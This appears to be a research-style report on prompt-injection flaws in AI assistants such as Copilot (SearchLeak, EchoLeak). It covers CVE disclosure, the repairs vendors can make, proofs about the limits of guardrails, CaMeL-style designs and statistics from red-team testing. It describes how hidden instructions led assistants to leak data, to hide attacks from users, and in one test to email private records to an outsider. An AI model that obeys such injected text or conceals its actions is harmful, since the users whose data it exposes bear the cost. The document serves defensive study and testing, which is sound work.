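SearchLeak's ratings ranged from medium to critical. Microsoft labelled it Critical on its own scale but gave it a CVSS score of 6.5 (medium). The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) scored it 7.5 (high). The Next Web reported that Microsoft and the NVD both scored it 6.5, but the change history in *CVE-2026-42824* (2026), a page on a vulnerability-tracking site, shows that the NVD added its own assessment on 8 June.

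The difference comes from a single item in the scoring formula, which covers whether the victim has to do anything. Microsoft said yes and the NVD said no. Microsoft seems to be right, since the victim had to click a link.

EchoLeak's scores are harder to judge. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), from the same tracking site, shows that Microsoft counted the harm as spreading beyond Copilot to other systems and allowed for some tampering with data. The NVD counted neither and gave EchoLeak the same ratings as SearchLeak, so it scores the two flaws as equally severe, while Microsoft's scores for them differ by 2.8 points.

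A customer has no patch to install, so it doesn't need the score to schedule one. It may still use the score to decide whether to search its logs, or it may write a score threshold into a contract. If a contract required the vendor to report every flaw scoring 7 or more, it would cover SearchLeak under the NVD's score but not under Microsoft's.

### What the audit log flaw means for past records

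An audit log records who opened which file and when. Until Microsoft completed its fix on 17 August 2025, Copilot could open a file for a user without recording it in the log. The fix could not fill in the entries that were already missing.

The gaps may go back to August 2024 or earlier. heise online's *AI assistant* reports that Michael Bargury, founder of an AI start-up, described the problem at the Black Hat security conference that month. A missing entry from before the fix therefore doesn't show that nobody used Copilot to open a file, though existing entries are still evidence that someone did.

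Gaps in the logs could change the outcome of an investigation into whether a departing employee took documents, or undermine a hospital's account of who had read a patient's records. Korman found the flaw by chance while testing his own company's product, so ordinary users may have caused gaps unintentionally. An organisation that relied on these logs may need to revisit its conclusions, but it can only do that if somebody tells it about the flaw.

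The period also covers EchoLeak, so a customer who searched its audit log for signs of that attack in the first half of 2025 may have been relying on an incomplete record. Microsoft said EchoLeak had affected no customers, and it may have had better records of its own, but customers had no way to check.

### The repairs open to a vendor

Microsoft's notice describes SearchLeak as "fully mitigated", which could refer to several different repairs. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) offers a way to tell them apart. He had already seen leaks like EchoLeak in a dozen products, and all of them combined access to private data, exposure to an outsider's text and a way to send data out. A repair that permanently removes one of those three things closes the whole class of attack, but most repairs don't permanently remove any of them.

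Blocking a route through which data can leave is probably the most dependable quick fix. The vendor removes a site from the approved list or updates the link filter to recognise another way of writing a link. This is ordinary code, so a tester can confirm that it works, and it holds whatever the model outputs. But it closes only that one route. Reddy and Gujral report that after EchoLeak, Microsoft began removing certain links and images from incoming external content. SearchLeak's instructions arrived in the address of a search page, so a check on incoming email would have missed them.

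A vendor can broaden this kind of repair. If Copilot's answers never loaded anything from outside the customer's organisation, attackers could not use images to send data out, though they might still have other routes. Similarly, Taler recommends cleaning up an answer as the browser displays it, which would defeat every attack that depends on the delay, whichever site the data leaves through.

Updating a classifier means training it on examples of the new attack. It should then catch that attack and close variants, but a reworded version may still get through. Ravia notes that good collections of real attacks to train on are scarce. There are also proven limits on what any filter can guarantee.

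Changing the system prompt, the vendor's standing instructions to the model, takes even less work. Reddy and Gujral suggest putting markers around text from outside and telling the model never to follow instructions between them. The vendor can do this quickly and reverse it if it causes trouble. But the model may still follow the attacker's instructions, so the change makes many attacks less likely to succeed without ruling any out.

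Retraining the model to give outside text less authority may also make it more resistant to attacks through routes nobody has discovered yet. But retraining is slower, can change how the model handles harmless requests, and doesn't rule out a successful attack. The vendor may also be unable to do it alone. Ravia says that Copilot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 at the time, so Microsoft might have needed OpenAI's help.

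Removing a feature can eliminate a class of attacks. If Copilot never reads outside email while internal files are in its context, an email can't do what the EchoLeak email did, however cleverly the attacker writes it. Microsoft's repairs reportedly included an option to restrict Copilot's use of outside communications in some situations. Reddy and Gujral acknowledge that Copilot may then miss relevant information. Many customers bought the product partly to deal with mail from outsiders, so vendors have a reason to use this repair sparingly.

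Gruss argued that the lasting solution was a new design that separates trusted instructions from untrusted data more clearly. Microsoft prefers to combine partial measures. Its *Safeguarding AI against jailbreaks and other prompt attacks* describes protections in the model, in a safety system around the model, and in the way users work with the product. Layers like these stop many attacks, and an attacker has to get past all of them, as EchoLeak and SearchLeak both did.

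Neither Microsoft's notice nor Taler's account identifies which repair ended SearchLeak. Fixing any one of the three chained weaknesses would have been enough. If Microsoft changed only Bing, the other two could remain, and an attacker could combine them with another way to send data out. Customers should therefore ask the vendor which weaknesses it removed.

### When a hosted flaw gets a CVE number

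For years, cloud vendors generally said nothing about a flaw unless customers had to act. Researchers at the cloud security company Wiz called for a catalogue of cloud flaws at Black Hat in 2021, SearchSecurity reported. In *Toward greater transparency* (2024), Microsoft committed to publishing CVE numbers for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers had nothing to install. heise online links the change to an earlier breach in which attackers, presumably Chinese, stole a master key to Microsoft's Azure cloud. Google Cloud has since made a similar promise, and Amazon assigned a CVE number to the flaw in Kiro Web.

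Microsoft's threshold is higher than the CVE Program's. The program recommends disclosing and numbering any flaw that could cause significant harm or that someone other than the vendor needs to act on or assess. Microsoft quoted an earlier version of this rule in its 2024 announcement and stressed that either condition was enough.

Korman asked for a CVE number for the audit log flaw. Microsoft first told him that numbers were for fixes that customers had to install themselves, which contradicted its own announcement. It then said it had rated the flaw Important, which is below the level at which it assigns numbers. Korman accepted that this fitted Microsoft's policy, but argued that the policy fell short of the CVE rules because customers needed to assess the risk for themselves. The wording of the rule seems to support him, although it is a recommendation and leaves the judgement to the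 vendor.

A finder can sometimes get a CVE number without the vendor's agreement. If the flaw is public and the vendor declines to assign a number or does not answer within 72 hours, the current rules require a body higher up in the CVE Program to decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability and, if it is, to have another organisation assign the number. This helps only finders who have published, and many may hesitate to publish because they depend on the vendor's goodwill.

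It also isn't always clear that a prompt injection has broken anything. TianPan.co's *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* (2026), a practitioner's essay, notes that an AI feature may be specified to do little more than respond helpfully. Someone who makes it respond unhelpfully may have found something the model has always done, and may be unable to reproduce it.

Microsoft's severity guide rates prompt injections by their consequences. An injection is Critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data or act with that user's privileges without the victim doing anything, and Important if the victim has to click. Microsoft does not count getting a product to reveal its system prompt as a vulnerability, and it assesses offensive output separately, without a severity rating. NVIDIA takes a similar view of what deserves a CVE number. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI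 Vendors* (2025) looks at how 264 vendors handle such reports.

Together, Microsoft's two policies imply that a one-click data theft from Copilot would normally be rated Important and get no CVE number. SearchLeak was one, yet Microsoft rated it Critical and published it. The guide takes into account how easy a flaw is to exploit, which may explain the rating. Action1's *CVE-2026-26133* labels another Copilot flaw Important even though it has a CVE number. Microsoft apparently sometimes publishes more than its policies require and sometimes only the minimum, so a customer can't infer much from the absence of a record.

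The records that do exist contain very little. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24299* (2026) and *CVE-2026-26164* (2026) reproduce two, published in March and May. Both have the same title as the SearchLeak record, and each describes its flaw in one sentence of standard phrases. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26129* repeats the assurance about full mitigation word for word. Customers know only from Varonis's account that SearchLeak involved a link to Copilot's search page and that they can look for such links in their own web traffic records.

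### Silent repair or notice

Vendors have the strongest case for not disclosing a flaw when customers don't need to act on it. Microsoft's *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022) points out that a cloud fix protects every user at once, whereas a conventional update protects only those who install it. A notice about a flaw that has already been fixed takes up security teams' scarce time. It can also help attackers, because a competitor's product may have the same weakness. The Langflow attackers needed only an advisory to work from.

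Customers want notice of a server-side fix mostly because of what may have happened before it. They still need to find out whether somebody took their data, whether they have a legal duty to report it, and which of their records they can trust. Sometimes they also have to make changes themselves. Wiz's *Increasing transparency in cloud security* describes a flaw in Microsoft's cloud database Cosmos DB that required users to replace their access keys by hand, without knowing clearly how long they had been exposed. Wiz complained that such flaws had no identifier, no severity score and no proper channel for telling customers.

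The objection about wasted time is weaker now, partly because of Microsoft's own efforts. In 2024 the company announced a new column in its security guide that shows whether customers need to act, so a busy team can filter out everything else. Extending the same treatment to flaws rated Important would add little work for those teams. The worry about helping attackers is a reason to wait until the repair is finished, leave out technical detail and warn other vendors first, but it is a weak reason to stay silent permanently.

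For the audit log flaw, the customer's case for being told seems clearly stronger. The flaw damaged records that customers use as evidence, and only they know which investigations or legal duties depended on those records. Microsoft could have written to Copilot customers privately, giving a range of dates but no technical detail. Silence is easier to defend when the vendor's records reliably show that nobody exploited the flaw, or when its testers found it before release.

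### A similar case at OpenAI, and how common such flaws are

OpenAI's ChatGPT had a comparable problem in August 2025 with Connectors, a feature that links it to a user's files in services such as Google Drive. A news summary reproduced in *CVE-2025-32711* describes a critical flaw in Connectors, called AgentFlayer, that let hidden instructions make ChatGPT leak data from the connected storage without a click from the user. ChatGPT has a different vendor and application code, but all three of Willison's conditions were present. That supports Gruss's view that EchoLeak came more from the way companies build these assistants than from a mistake specific to Microsoft.

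It is much harder to estimate how common such flaws are. Aim's researchers spent about three months looking for flaws in Copilot. As with open-source projects, a less popular assistant's clean record may only mean that nobody has searched it as thoroughly. The finders also have a commercial interest, since Aim offered guardrails against the kind of attack it had discovered, and finding a striking flaw in a famous product is good advertising. Researchers seldom report the months in which they found nothing, so nobody can calculate how many flaws are found per month of searching.

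A rising count of vulnerability reports can mislead when the number of programmes accepting them is also rising. 2025 figures from HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people to report flaws, are quoted by TianPan.co. Valid reports of AI vulnerabilities rose by 210 per cent while the number of programmes accepting them rose by 270 per cent, which implies that the average programme received about 16 per cent fewer than before. Prompt injection findings rose by 540 per cent, or about 70 per cent per programme. Assistants may have become easier to attack this way, or more people may have learned how to do it.

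## What formal results say about fixing and testing language models

Testers can try a filter only against attacks that somebody has thought of, which limits what a vendor can promise after fixing a flaw like EchoLeak or SearchLeak. A mathematical proof can also cover attacks that nobody has invented yet. Some recent theorems concern what filters can never do. Others guarantee that a fooled model cannot cause certain kinds of harm if the product around it meets specified conditions.

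### The NIST proof

On 9 June 2026 NIST, the US standards body, announced a proof by one of its scientists that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt (one written to get past a product's rules). *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) treats a product's guardrails as a program that receives a statement and a proposed proof, and accepts them only if the statement is true and the proof is valid.

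Vassilev first assumes that prompts can be any length and that computing power is unlimited. A policy then forbids infinitely many prompts, because putting a harmless remark in front of a forbidden prompt creates another forbidden prompt. Under the theorem, every checker has some true statement about the forbidden prompts that it cannot verify, whatever proof it is given.

The argument adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931. It uses the statement "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than n bits", which must be true of infinitely many forbidden prompts, since there are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer and each outputs at most one prompt. Suppose the checker could verify the statement for one of these prompts. Somebody could then write a program that goes through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first prompt for which the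 checker accepts a proof. The only part of this program that grows with n is the number n itself, which takes little space (a million fits in 20 bits). For a large enough n, the program is therefore shorter than n bits, yet it outputs a prompt that no program that short can output. This contradiction means the checker can never verify the statement for such an n.

This is sound as a result about checkers, but the unverifiable statement concerns the length of programs, not whether a prompt is harmful. Vassilev moves from one to the other in a single sentence: "Thus, there are adversarial prompts that will evade any policy". That step needs its own argument, because a guardrail can block a prompt without proving anything about program lengths. For example, a guardrail that blocked every prompt would be useless, but no attack would get past it, even though it couldn't verify the statement about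 program lengths either.

A second theorem extends the result to real products, which limit prompt length. Its proof seems to have a further gap, because the search program must contain the checker and still be shorter than the longest prompts. A limit of a million tokens allows about four megabytes of text, but a guardrail that is itself a billion-parameter model takes up about two gigabytes. With a checker of that size, the proof no longer reaches a contradiction.

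Even if every step held, the theorem would not show how hard attacks are to find. Vassilev points out that the proof gives attackers no method for finding them. A successful prompt might exist among more prompts than anyone could ever try. NIST advises searching constantly for new attacks, updating the guardrails against them, and planning to limit the damage and recover quickly when one succeeds. The aim is to make finding an attack take more resources than attackers have. This advice is sensible, though experience with attacks supports it more than the argument from Gödel does. A vendor can't cite the proof as a reason to leave a known attack unfixed.

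### Filters weaker than the model they protect

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) require that a filter let ordinary prompts through, which rules out a guardrail that blocks everything. They also assume that the filter runs much faster than the model. Vendors usually want this, since a filter as large as the model would roughly double the cost of each answer.

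Their attack encrypts a harmful request with a key that is the answer to a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that takes a known amount of time however many computers work on it. The attacker multiplies two large primes. Solving the puzzle means squaring a number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by that product. The attacker knows the two primes and can take a shortcut to the answer, but everyone else has to do the squarings one after another.

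The attacker then has to make the prompt look innocent. A program that generates text picks each word partly at random, so the attacker replaces the random numbers with the bits of the puzzle and the encrypted request. The result reads like any other text from that program. A specially built model can recover the bits from the choice of words, solve the puzzle, decrypt the request and carry it out. A filter that runs much faster than the model cannot solve the puzzle in time, and without the solution it cannot distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

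The proof relies on a standard assumption in cryptography, that such puzzles have no general shortcut. The larger limitation is that the proof uses a specially built model. An ordinary chatbot isn't built to look for puzzles in its users' choice of words, so the theorem rules out a filter that protects every possible model but doesn't show that the filter on any particular product will fail. Ball and colleagues accept that the model is contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses have turned into real ones before. In 2016, for example, a thief used a seemingly artificial flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain to take more than $60 million.

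Cruder attacks already exploit differences between what the filter and the model can interpret. Vassilev describes one that spelled out a forbidden word as a picture made of keyboard characters and told the model how to read it. A filter that cannot read the picture will miss the word. Customers who put a small, cheap filter in front of a large model can expect it to miss attacks like this. A filter as capable as the model could catch many of them, but Ball and colleagues ask what would then ensure that the filter itself behaves as intended.

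A similar proven limit applies to filters that check the model's answers, even if the filter has more computing time than the model. The proof assumes that harm can be very hard to recognise in the text itself. A mild example would be a long business plan that quietly shuts out certain customers.

David C argued in December 2025 that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. This argument is not a theorem, but it applies more directly to products on sale because it rests on how current models read text. Even with a complete fix available, SQL injection attacks took about a decade to become rare after they peaked around 2010, and breaches continued in the meantime. David C tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection, and adds that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

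### Designs that restrict a misled model

These limits on filters don't apply to ordinary code that refuses an action whatever the model outputs. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, puts such code around two models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how this kind of design handles a request to find some meeting notes and send a summary to a colleague. A planning model, which sees only the user's request, writes a short program to find the notes, have them summarised and send the summary to that colleague. A second, quarantined model reads the notes but cannot use any tools.

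If an attacker has planted an instruction in the notes, the quarantined model may well follow it, but it can only write a bad summary. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposed extension of the design, describes this as an injection that can only change the value of a variable. Outside text therefore cannot add an action to the plan, though it may influence which planned branch the program takes.

That alone would not stop an attacker from changing an account number that the plan copies from a document. CaMeL therefore also labels each value with its source and who may read it, and code checks these labels before any tool runs. For example, a policy could block an email that would send private data to someone not allowed to see it.

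A simpler restriction is to take away the agent's tools. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) compares an agent with an imaginary twin that has the same plan and restrictions but never obeys outside text. The agent is secure if attackers can learn nothing through it that they could not have learned from the twin. For example, if an assistant's job is to send the user's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting, an injection that obtains the calendar does not make the assistant insecure, but one that obtains a password reset code does.

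Dongol gave a computer-checked proof that an agent meets this standard if, before first reading outside text, it permanently gives up every tool an injection could misuse. The proof covers injections that trigger one tool call each, and assumes that secrets do not affect when the model obeys them. The timing matters because an agent that reads an email and gives up its sending tool two steps later can send an injected message in between.

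Asking the user for approval provides less protection than it seems to. If the user approves "send an email" but not the exact text, an injected instruction can use that approval first to send private data, and the user's own reply is not sent. Customers can easily check whether a product asks users to approve the action or the exact text.

### Where the guarantees stop

Dongol lists seven conditions that the surrounding software must meet. One is that displaying an answer has no effect an outsider can see, such as loading an image, a condition that EchoLeak violated. Another is that attackers cannot write to any source the agent trusts, which rules out a calendar that accepts invitations from strangers. The theorem does not cover agents whose model chooses each action as it goes along, or attacks that do damage without leaking anything, such as deleting files.

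In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found gaps in how CaMeL's code tracks secrets. For example, a program might set a note to "rich" and change it to "not rich" only if the user's bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips the change, so CaMeL never marks the note as secret, and a later step can email it to an attacker. They also wrote a small programming language for agents and gave a computer-checked proof that this kind of leak cannot occur in it.

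The guarantee can also fail when one protected agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents, with the labelling policies switched off, and asked it to send a coworker a summary of some job applications. The database contained an attacker's instruction. The first two agents handled it safely as data. The coordinating agent then pasted the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. When the researchers passed outside data through a separate channel, no attack in their tests succeeded. A customer whose product uses several agents should ask whether the vendor's guarantee covers the whole system or each agent separately.

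This approach also cannot stop one kind of attack without preventing the agent from doing its task. Garby and colleagues ran 1,296 attacks on their own agent in a simulated bank, and two succeeded. In both, the user had told the agent to read a file and make whatever payment it specified, and the attacker had replaced the file, so the agent was doing what its user had asked. Blocking all payments that depend on a file's contents stops the attack, but then the agent can no longer pay a genuine bill from a file.

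### The cost in usefulness

A planner that must write its program before seeing any data cannot react to surprises. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the effect on a set of industrial maintenance tasks, again without the labelling policies. CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, so better planners seem to lose less.

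The policies also reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. In the simulated bank, CaMeL running on GPT-5.2 completed 66.7 per cent of task runs with its policies off and 37.5 per cent with them on. The agent that Garby and colleagues built completed 75 per cent with its protections on, partly because its planner can mark a particular piece of outside data in advance as trusted. These figures are rough, since they come from 16 tasks, each run three times. They still suggest that much of the loss comes from how strictly a product applies its policies, and a vendor can adjust that strictness at some risk.

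Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking are harder to restrict, because the planner must account for screens it will never see. The system in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) kept at most 57 per cent of the performance of leading models. Attackers could not add new actions, but a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement could still get the agent to click through to a malicious site. Labelling policies help little here, because a click can have almost any effect.

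The extra model calls also cost money. *CapLite* (2026) reports that, in tests on small models, CaMeL used 93,700 tokens per task, compared with 28,000 for an unprotected agent. CapLite, a rival design, used 17,100 and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL, so the high token use may be due more to CaMeL's particular design than to restrictive designs in general.

Ruling out whole classes of attack seems worth losing a fifth of an assistant's usefulness if the assistant can move money or read all of a company's files. The trade-off is much worse for a chatbot that can only read public web pages.

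### What a clean test proves

Most vendors offer test results instead of a proof, and the best possible result is that no attack worked. Suppose each attempt has the same chance p of succeeding and no attempt affects another. The chance that one attempt fails is 1 − p, and the chance that all n fail is (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a clean result would be a remarkable piece of luck. The usual convention is to rule out any p that would give a clean result less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest rate that survives, the 95 per cent upper bound, solves

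(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is roughly 3/n.

If 300 attack attempts all fail, the rule of three puts the 95 per cent upper limit on the success rate at 3/300, or 1 per cent; the exact figure is 0.994 per cent. At that rate, attackers who made 10,000 attempts would expect about 99 successes. The true rate could be far lower, even zero, but the test cannot rule out a rate that high.

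| Attempts, none successful | Upper bound on success rate | Successes this allows in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 582 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 99 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The rule works well for checking a particular repair. If a vendor retrains its model and then repeats the original attack 20 times without success, the attack could still work about one time in seven. Repeating the same prompt in fresh conversations nearly satisfies the rule's assumptions, because only the model's random choice of words varies.

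Large test suites satisfy the rule's assumptions less well. Peters-Gill and colleagues recorded no successes in 949 attacks on GPT-5.5 without CaMeL protection. The rule puts the upper bound on the attack success rate at 0.3 per cent, and their slightly more conservative formula puts it at 0.4. But the 949 cases paired 97 user tasks with only 35 attack goals. If success depends mostly on the goal, the test is closer to 35 attempts than to 949, and the bound rises to about 8 per cent. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against taking the result as evidence of general robustness. Garby and colleagues allowed for a similar problem. Their 141 clean runs were three repeats of 47 cases, so they calculated the uncertainty from 47.

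An adaptive attacker violates the assumptions by revising each attempt in response to the last. Later attempts therefore depend on earlier ones, and their chance of success can rise as the attacker learns from failures. Suppose one wording in ten million gets past a product's defences nine times out of ten, and no other wording ever works. A tester who tries 300 wordings at random will almost certainly see no successes, and will correctly conclude that random attempts succeed less than 1 per cent of the time. But an attacker who finds the wording that works can send it 10,000 times and expect 9,000 successes.

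Dongol cites experiments in which adaptive attacks got past twelve published defences. If a skilled red team tries to adapt its attacks to a system's defences and fails, that is better evidence of security than a test with 300 stock prompts. But it can't be converted into an attack success rate, because the team's attempts are not a random sample of what attackers will do. Adapting an attack takes repeated tries, some of which leave traces. David C recommends logging failed tool calls and responding to them, since they may come from an attacker still refining an attack.

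## Security tests of AI products and what they show

No proof or vendor's test result covers a product exactly as one customer has set it up, with that customer's files, connectors and permissions. Somebody has to attack that setup to learn how secure it is. With a hosted service, this means attacking the vendor's servers, so the customer needs the vendor's permission.

### The vendor's testing rules

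Microsoft's rules for testing its online services, including its AI services, are the same for outside researchers, customers and any consultants a customer hires. Testers may create test accounts and trial tenants (a tenant is a customer's own separate area of a cloud service). They may try to bypass an AI product's restrictions, including those in its system prompt, within a tenant they own or have permission to test. They may not access other people's data, use passwords or keys that aren't theirs, or run automated tests that generate excessive traffic. Microsoft gives no figure for "excessive", so a customer planning thousands of automated prompts should probably ask first.

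The most limiting rule is that a tester whose attack works must report the flaw immediately and go no further than an initial demonstration. Someone who tricks an assistant into running code may not explore what else the code could reach, so the customer learns that the flaw exists but not how much damage it could do. A tester who finds someone else's data must stop, tell Microsoft and delete it. Breaking the rules can lead to a suspended account or legal action.

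These rules are Microsoft's, and they don't cover its subsidiaries GitHub and LinkedIn, which have their own processes. If an AI feature runs on a model from another supplier, the customer should also ask whether the software vendor's permission covers attacks on that model. Some vendors pay for testers' findings. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* offers $100 to $30,000 for a qualifying report.

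### Deciding what to test

The customer first lists what an attacker might want, such as salary files, client records or the ability to send email as an employee. It then describes each forbidden outcome precisely enough that two people would agree on whether it happened. "The assistant leaks data" is too vague, but testers can check whether a sales account obtained text from a personnel file.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a test format that customers can copy. Each scenario specifies an ordinary user task, the place where an attacker can insert text, the harmful action and the criteria for success. Nearly all the scenarios also require the assistant to hide the attack from the user in its final answer, since that is usually all the user reads. Testers should therefore check the mail server and activity logs as well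 as the answers.

AI products need separate tests for ordinary software flaws and for the model's behaviour. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's AI red team, founded in 2018, learned this in practice. SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products* reports that the team had carried out 80 operations since 2021. Only 24 per cent of the products were models, and the rest were applications and features (45 per cent), plugins (16 per cent) and copilots (15 per cent).

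The summary of BlueHat India's 2024 talk on the same work, *Lessons Learned from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Applications*, puts traditional security failures ahead of prompt injection. One example is credentials left in Copilot's source code. The summary gives no counts, and customers can't read that source code. Even so, the summary gives them a good reason not to spend their whole testing budget on hostile prompts.

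### Repeating attempts and scoring by harm

NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests in which staff at its AI centre, CAISI, attacked an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet in simulated workplaces. Across five harmful tasks, attacks succeeded 57 per cent of the time on a single try and 80 per cent of the time within 25 tries. If every try had carried the same independent 57 per cent chance of success, attacks would have succeeded in practically every case within 25 tries. They failed in a fifth of cases, so some cases were much harder to attack than others.

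A newer model showed a similar pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7 per cent chance of success, the rates would have been 38 per cent for ten attempts and 99 per cent for a hundred. A customer therefore can't calculate the risk from a persistent attacker using a single-attempt score, and the tester has to make repeated attempts to measure it.

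The average success rate also doesn't show how much harm each attack would do. NIST's five tasks ranged from emailing a stranger a harmless message to copying the user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. Stealing files worked less often than some of the other attacks but would do far more damage than a stray email. Running a malicious program was highly successful and highly damaging. A test report should list each outcome separately, with the harm beside the success rate.

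### A worked example

Suppose a company is considering a hosted assistant that can search its documents and staff email and send messages. The vendor allows testing in a trial tenant, so the company sets one up with the settings it plans to use. It creates a sales account, a personnel account and an outside mailbox for the attacker.

The testers fill the tenant with marker data instead of real files. These are fake contracts and salary records, each containing a unique code. If a code turns up in the attacker's mailbox, the testers know which file leaked, and no real person's data has been exposed. A simple program can search for the codes, so the testers don't have to rely on an AI grader. They should still read a sample of the answers, because a model may reveal a salary without repeating the code next to it.

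| Forbidden outcome | Attempts | Successes | Harm in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales account opens the personnel account's saved conversations | 10 | 0 | High |
| Sales account gets salary records just by asking | 20, one per folder | 1 | High |
| Planted document changes a supplier's bank details in an answer | 100 | 31 | Moderate, since staff phone suppliers before changing a payment |
| Outside email makes the assistant send a contract to the attacker | 300 | 3 | Severe |
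| Outside email makes the assistant delete a file | 5 | 0 | Severe |

The salary leak happened because somebody had left one folder open to all staff and the assistant made it easy to find, not because of how the model handles hostile text. As for the last outcome, the assistant has no tool for deleting files. The five failed attempts confirm this, but would be weak evidence on their own.

All three successful contract leaks came from one of the 30 wordings tested. The testers tried each wording ten times, so the overall success rate was 1 per cent, but that wording worked three times in ten. If an attacker sent that email to ten employees and each one's assistant read it once, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97 per cent. Ten tries is a small sample, and the wording's true success rate could plausibly be as low as 7 per cent, but even then the attacker would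 have about an even chance of at least one leak.

The test can also show whether the company would notice an attack. Microsoft, for instance, gives Copilot customers logs that flag suspected injections and identify the SharePoint file that contained them. If a similar log flagged 240 of the 300 emails in this test but only one of the three that worked, the company would have missed two of the three thefts despite an 80 per cent detection rate.

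The company decides to launch the assistant for document search only. It closes the open folder, disconnects outside email and limits sending to colleagues. It keeps its rule about phoning suppliers and reports the wording that worked to the vendor. If it had ranked the problems by success rate, it would have put the bank details first and might have accepted the contract leak as a 1 per cent risk.

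When the vendor says it has fixed the leak, the company tries the wording that caused it another 100 times. If every attempt fails, the 3/n rule rules out a success rate above about 3 per cent for that wording. Somebody who knows what the vendor changed should then write new attacks on the fix. A good result applies only to the version tested, and the vendor may change the model the following week.

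### How much the attacker's effort matters

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, studied what happens when attackers do much more than try thirty wordings. They attacked each of 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, with methods that learned from failed attempts. Some methods were automated, and more than 500 people also took part in an online contest. The success rate rose above 90 per cent for most of the defences.

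Two of the defences added wording around the user's request or the outside text. Standard attacks succeeded against them as little as 1 per cent of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. Against a model trained to resist injection, the success rate rose from 2 per cent with standard attacks to 96 per cent with adaptive ones. Three of the four separate filters, including Google's commercial product Model Armor, let through more than 90 per cent of adaptive attacks, and the fourth let through 71 per cent. Many of the successful texts contained nothing obviously hostile and presented the harmful step as a routine part of the user's task.

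Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large amounts of computing power, and the attack on the filters had access to each filter's confidence score. They were testing whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take, so their results don't show how many real attackers would make the effort. They do show that a near-zero success rate for a fixed list of attacks is almost no evidence that a defence will stop a determined attacker. NIST found much the same on a smaller scale, when testers who wrote new attacks for Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the success rate from 11 per cent to 81 per cent.

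Both models and attackers have improved since then. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used teams of AI agents to attack seven models in 100 simulated scenarios. Sixteen agents shared notes on what had worked and had up to 320 attempts per scenario between them. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which a model resisted every attempt.

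| Model under attack | Weaker attacker (Gemini 3.8 Flash), 150 tries | Stronger attacker (Gemini 4 Argon), 150 tries | Stronger attacker, all 320 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 87 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73 | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70 | 31 | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3 | 1 | 1 |

A test using only the weaker attacker would have given Gemini 4 Argon a perfect score. The stronger attacker, which had more tries, succeeded in a third of the scenarios. When a vendor reports a clean test, the customer should ask which attacker the test used and how many tries it had.

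The figures probably overstate the danger in a finished product. The tests ran without Google's defences outside the model, and the attackers only had to trigger an irrelevant action, such as logging a blood pressure reading during a tutoring request. A model might well be more likely to refuse an instruction to steal files. In a smaller trial against Gemini 3.6 Flash with the outside defences on, the agents succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 tries. That trial used different scenarios and a different attacker, so the lower rate can't be attributed to the defences alone.

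Defences that restrict an agent's actions from outside the model may hold up better. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites results for one of them, Progent, whose developers tested it with adaptive attacks and reported attack success rates of roughly 0.5 to 4.2 per cent. Developers may not be the strongest attackers of their own system, so the paper aimed to repeat the experiment independently.

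### Public attack competitions

Testers can also attract more attackers by offering prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a contest that the security company Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 simulated settings for a share of $171,800. They made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Every model failed at least once in every setting.

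Attacks hidden in outside data succeeded 27.1 per cent of the time on average, compared with 5.7 per cent for attacks typed directly into the chat. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, at 36.8 per cent compared with 4.2 per cent. A customer that tests a product only by typing hostile requests into the chat could therefore miss the more dangerous kind of attack.

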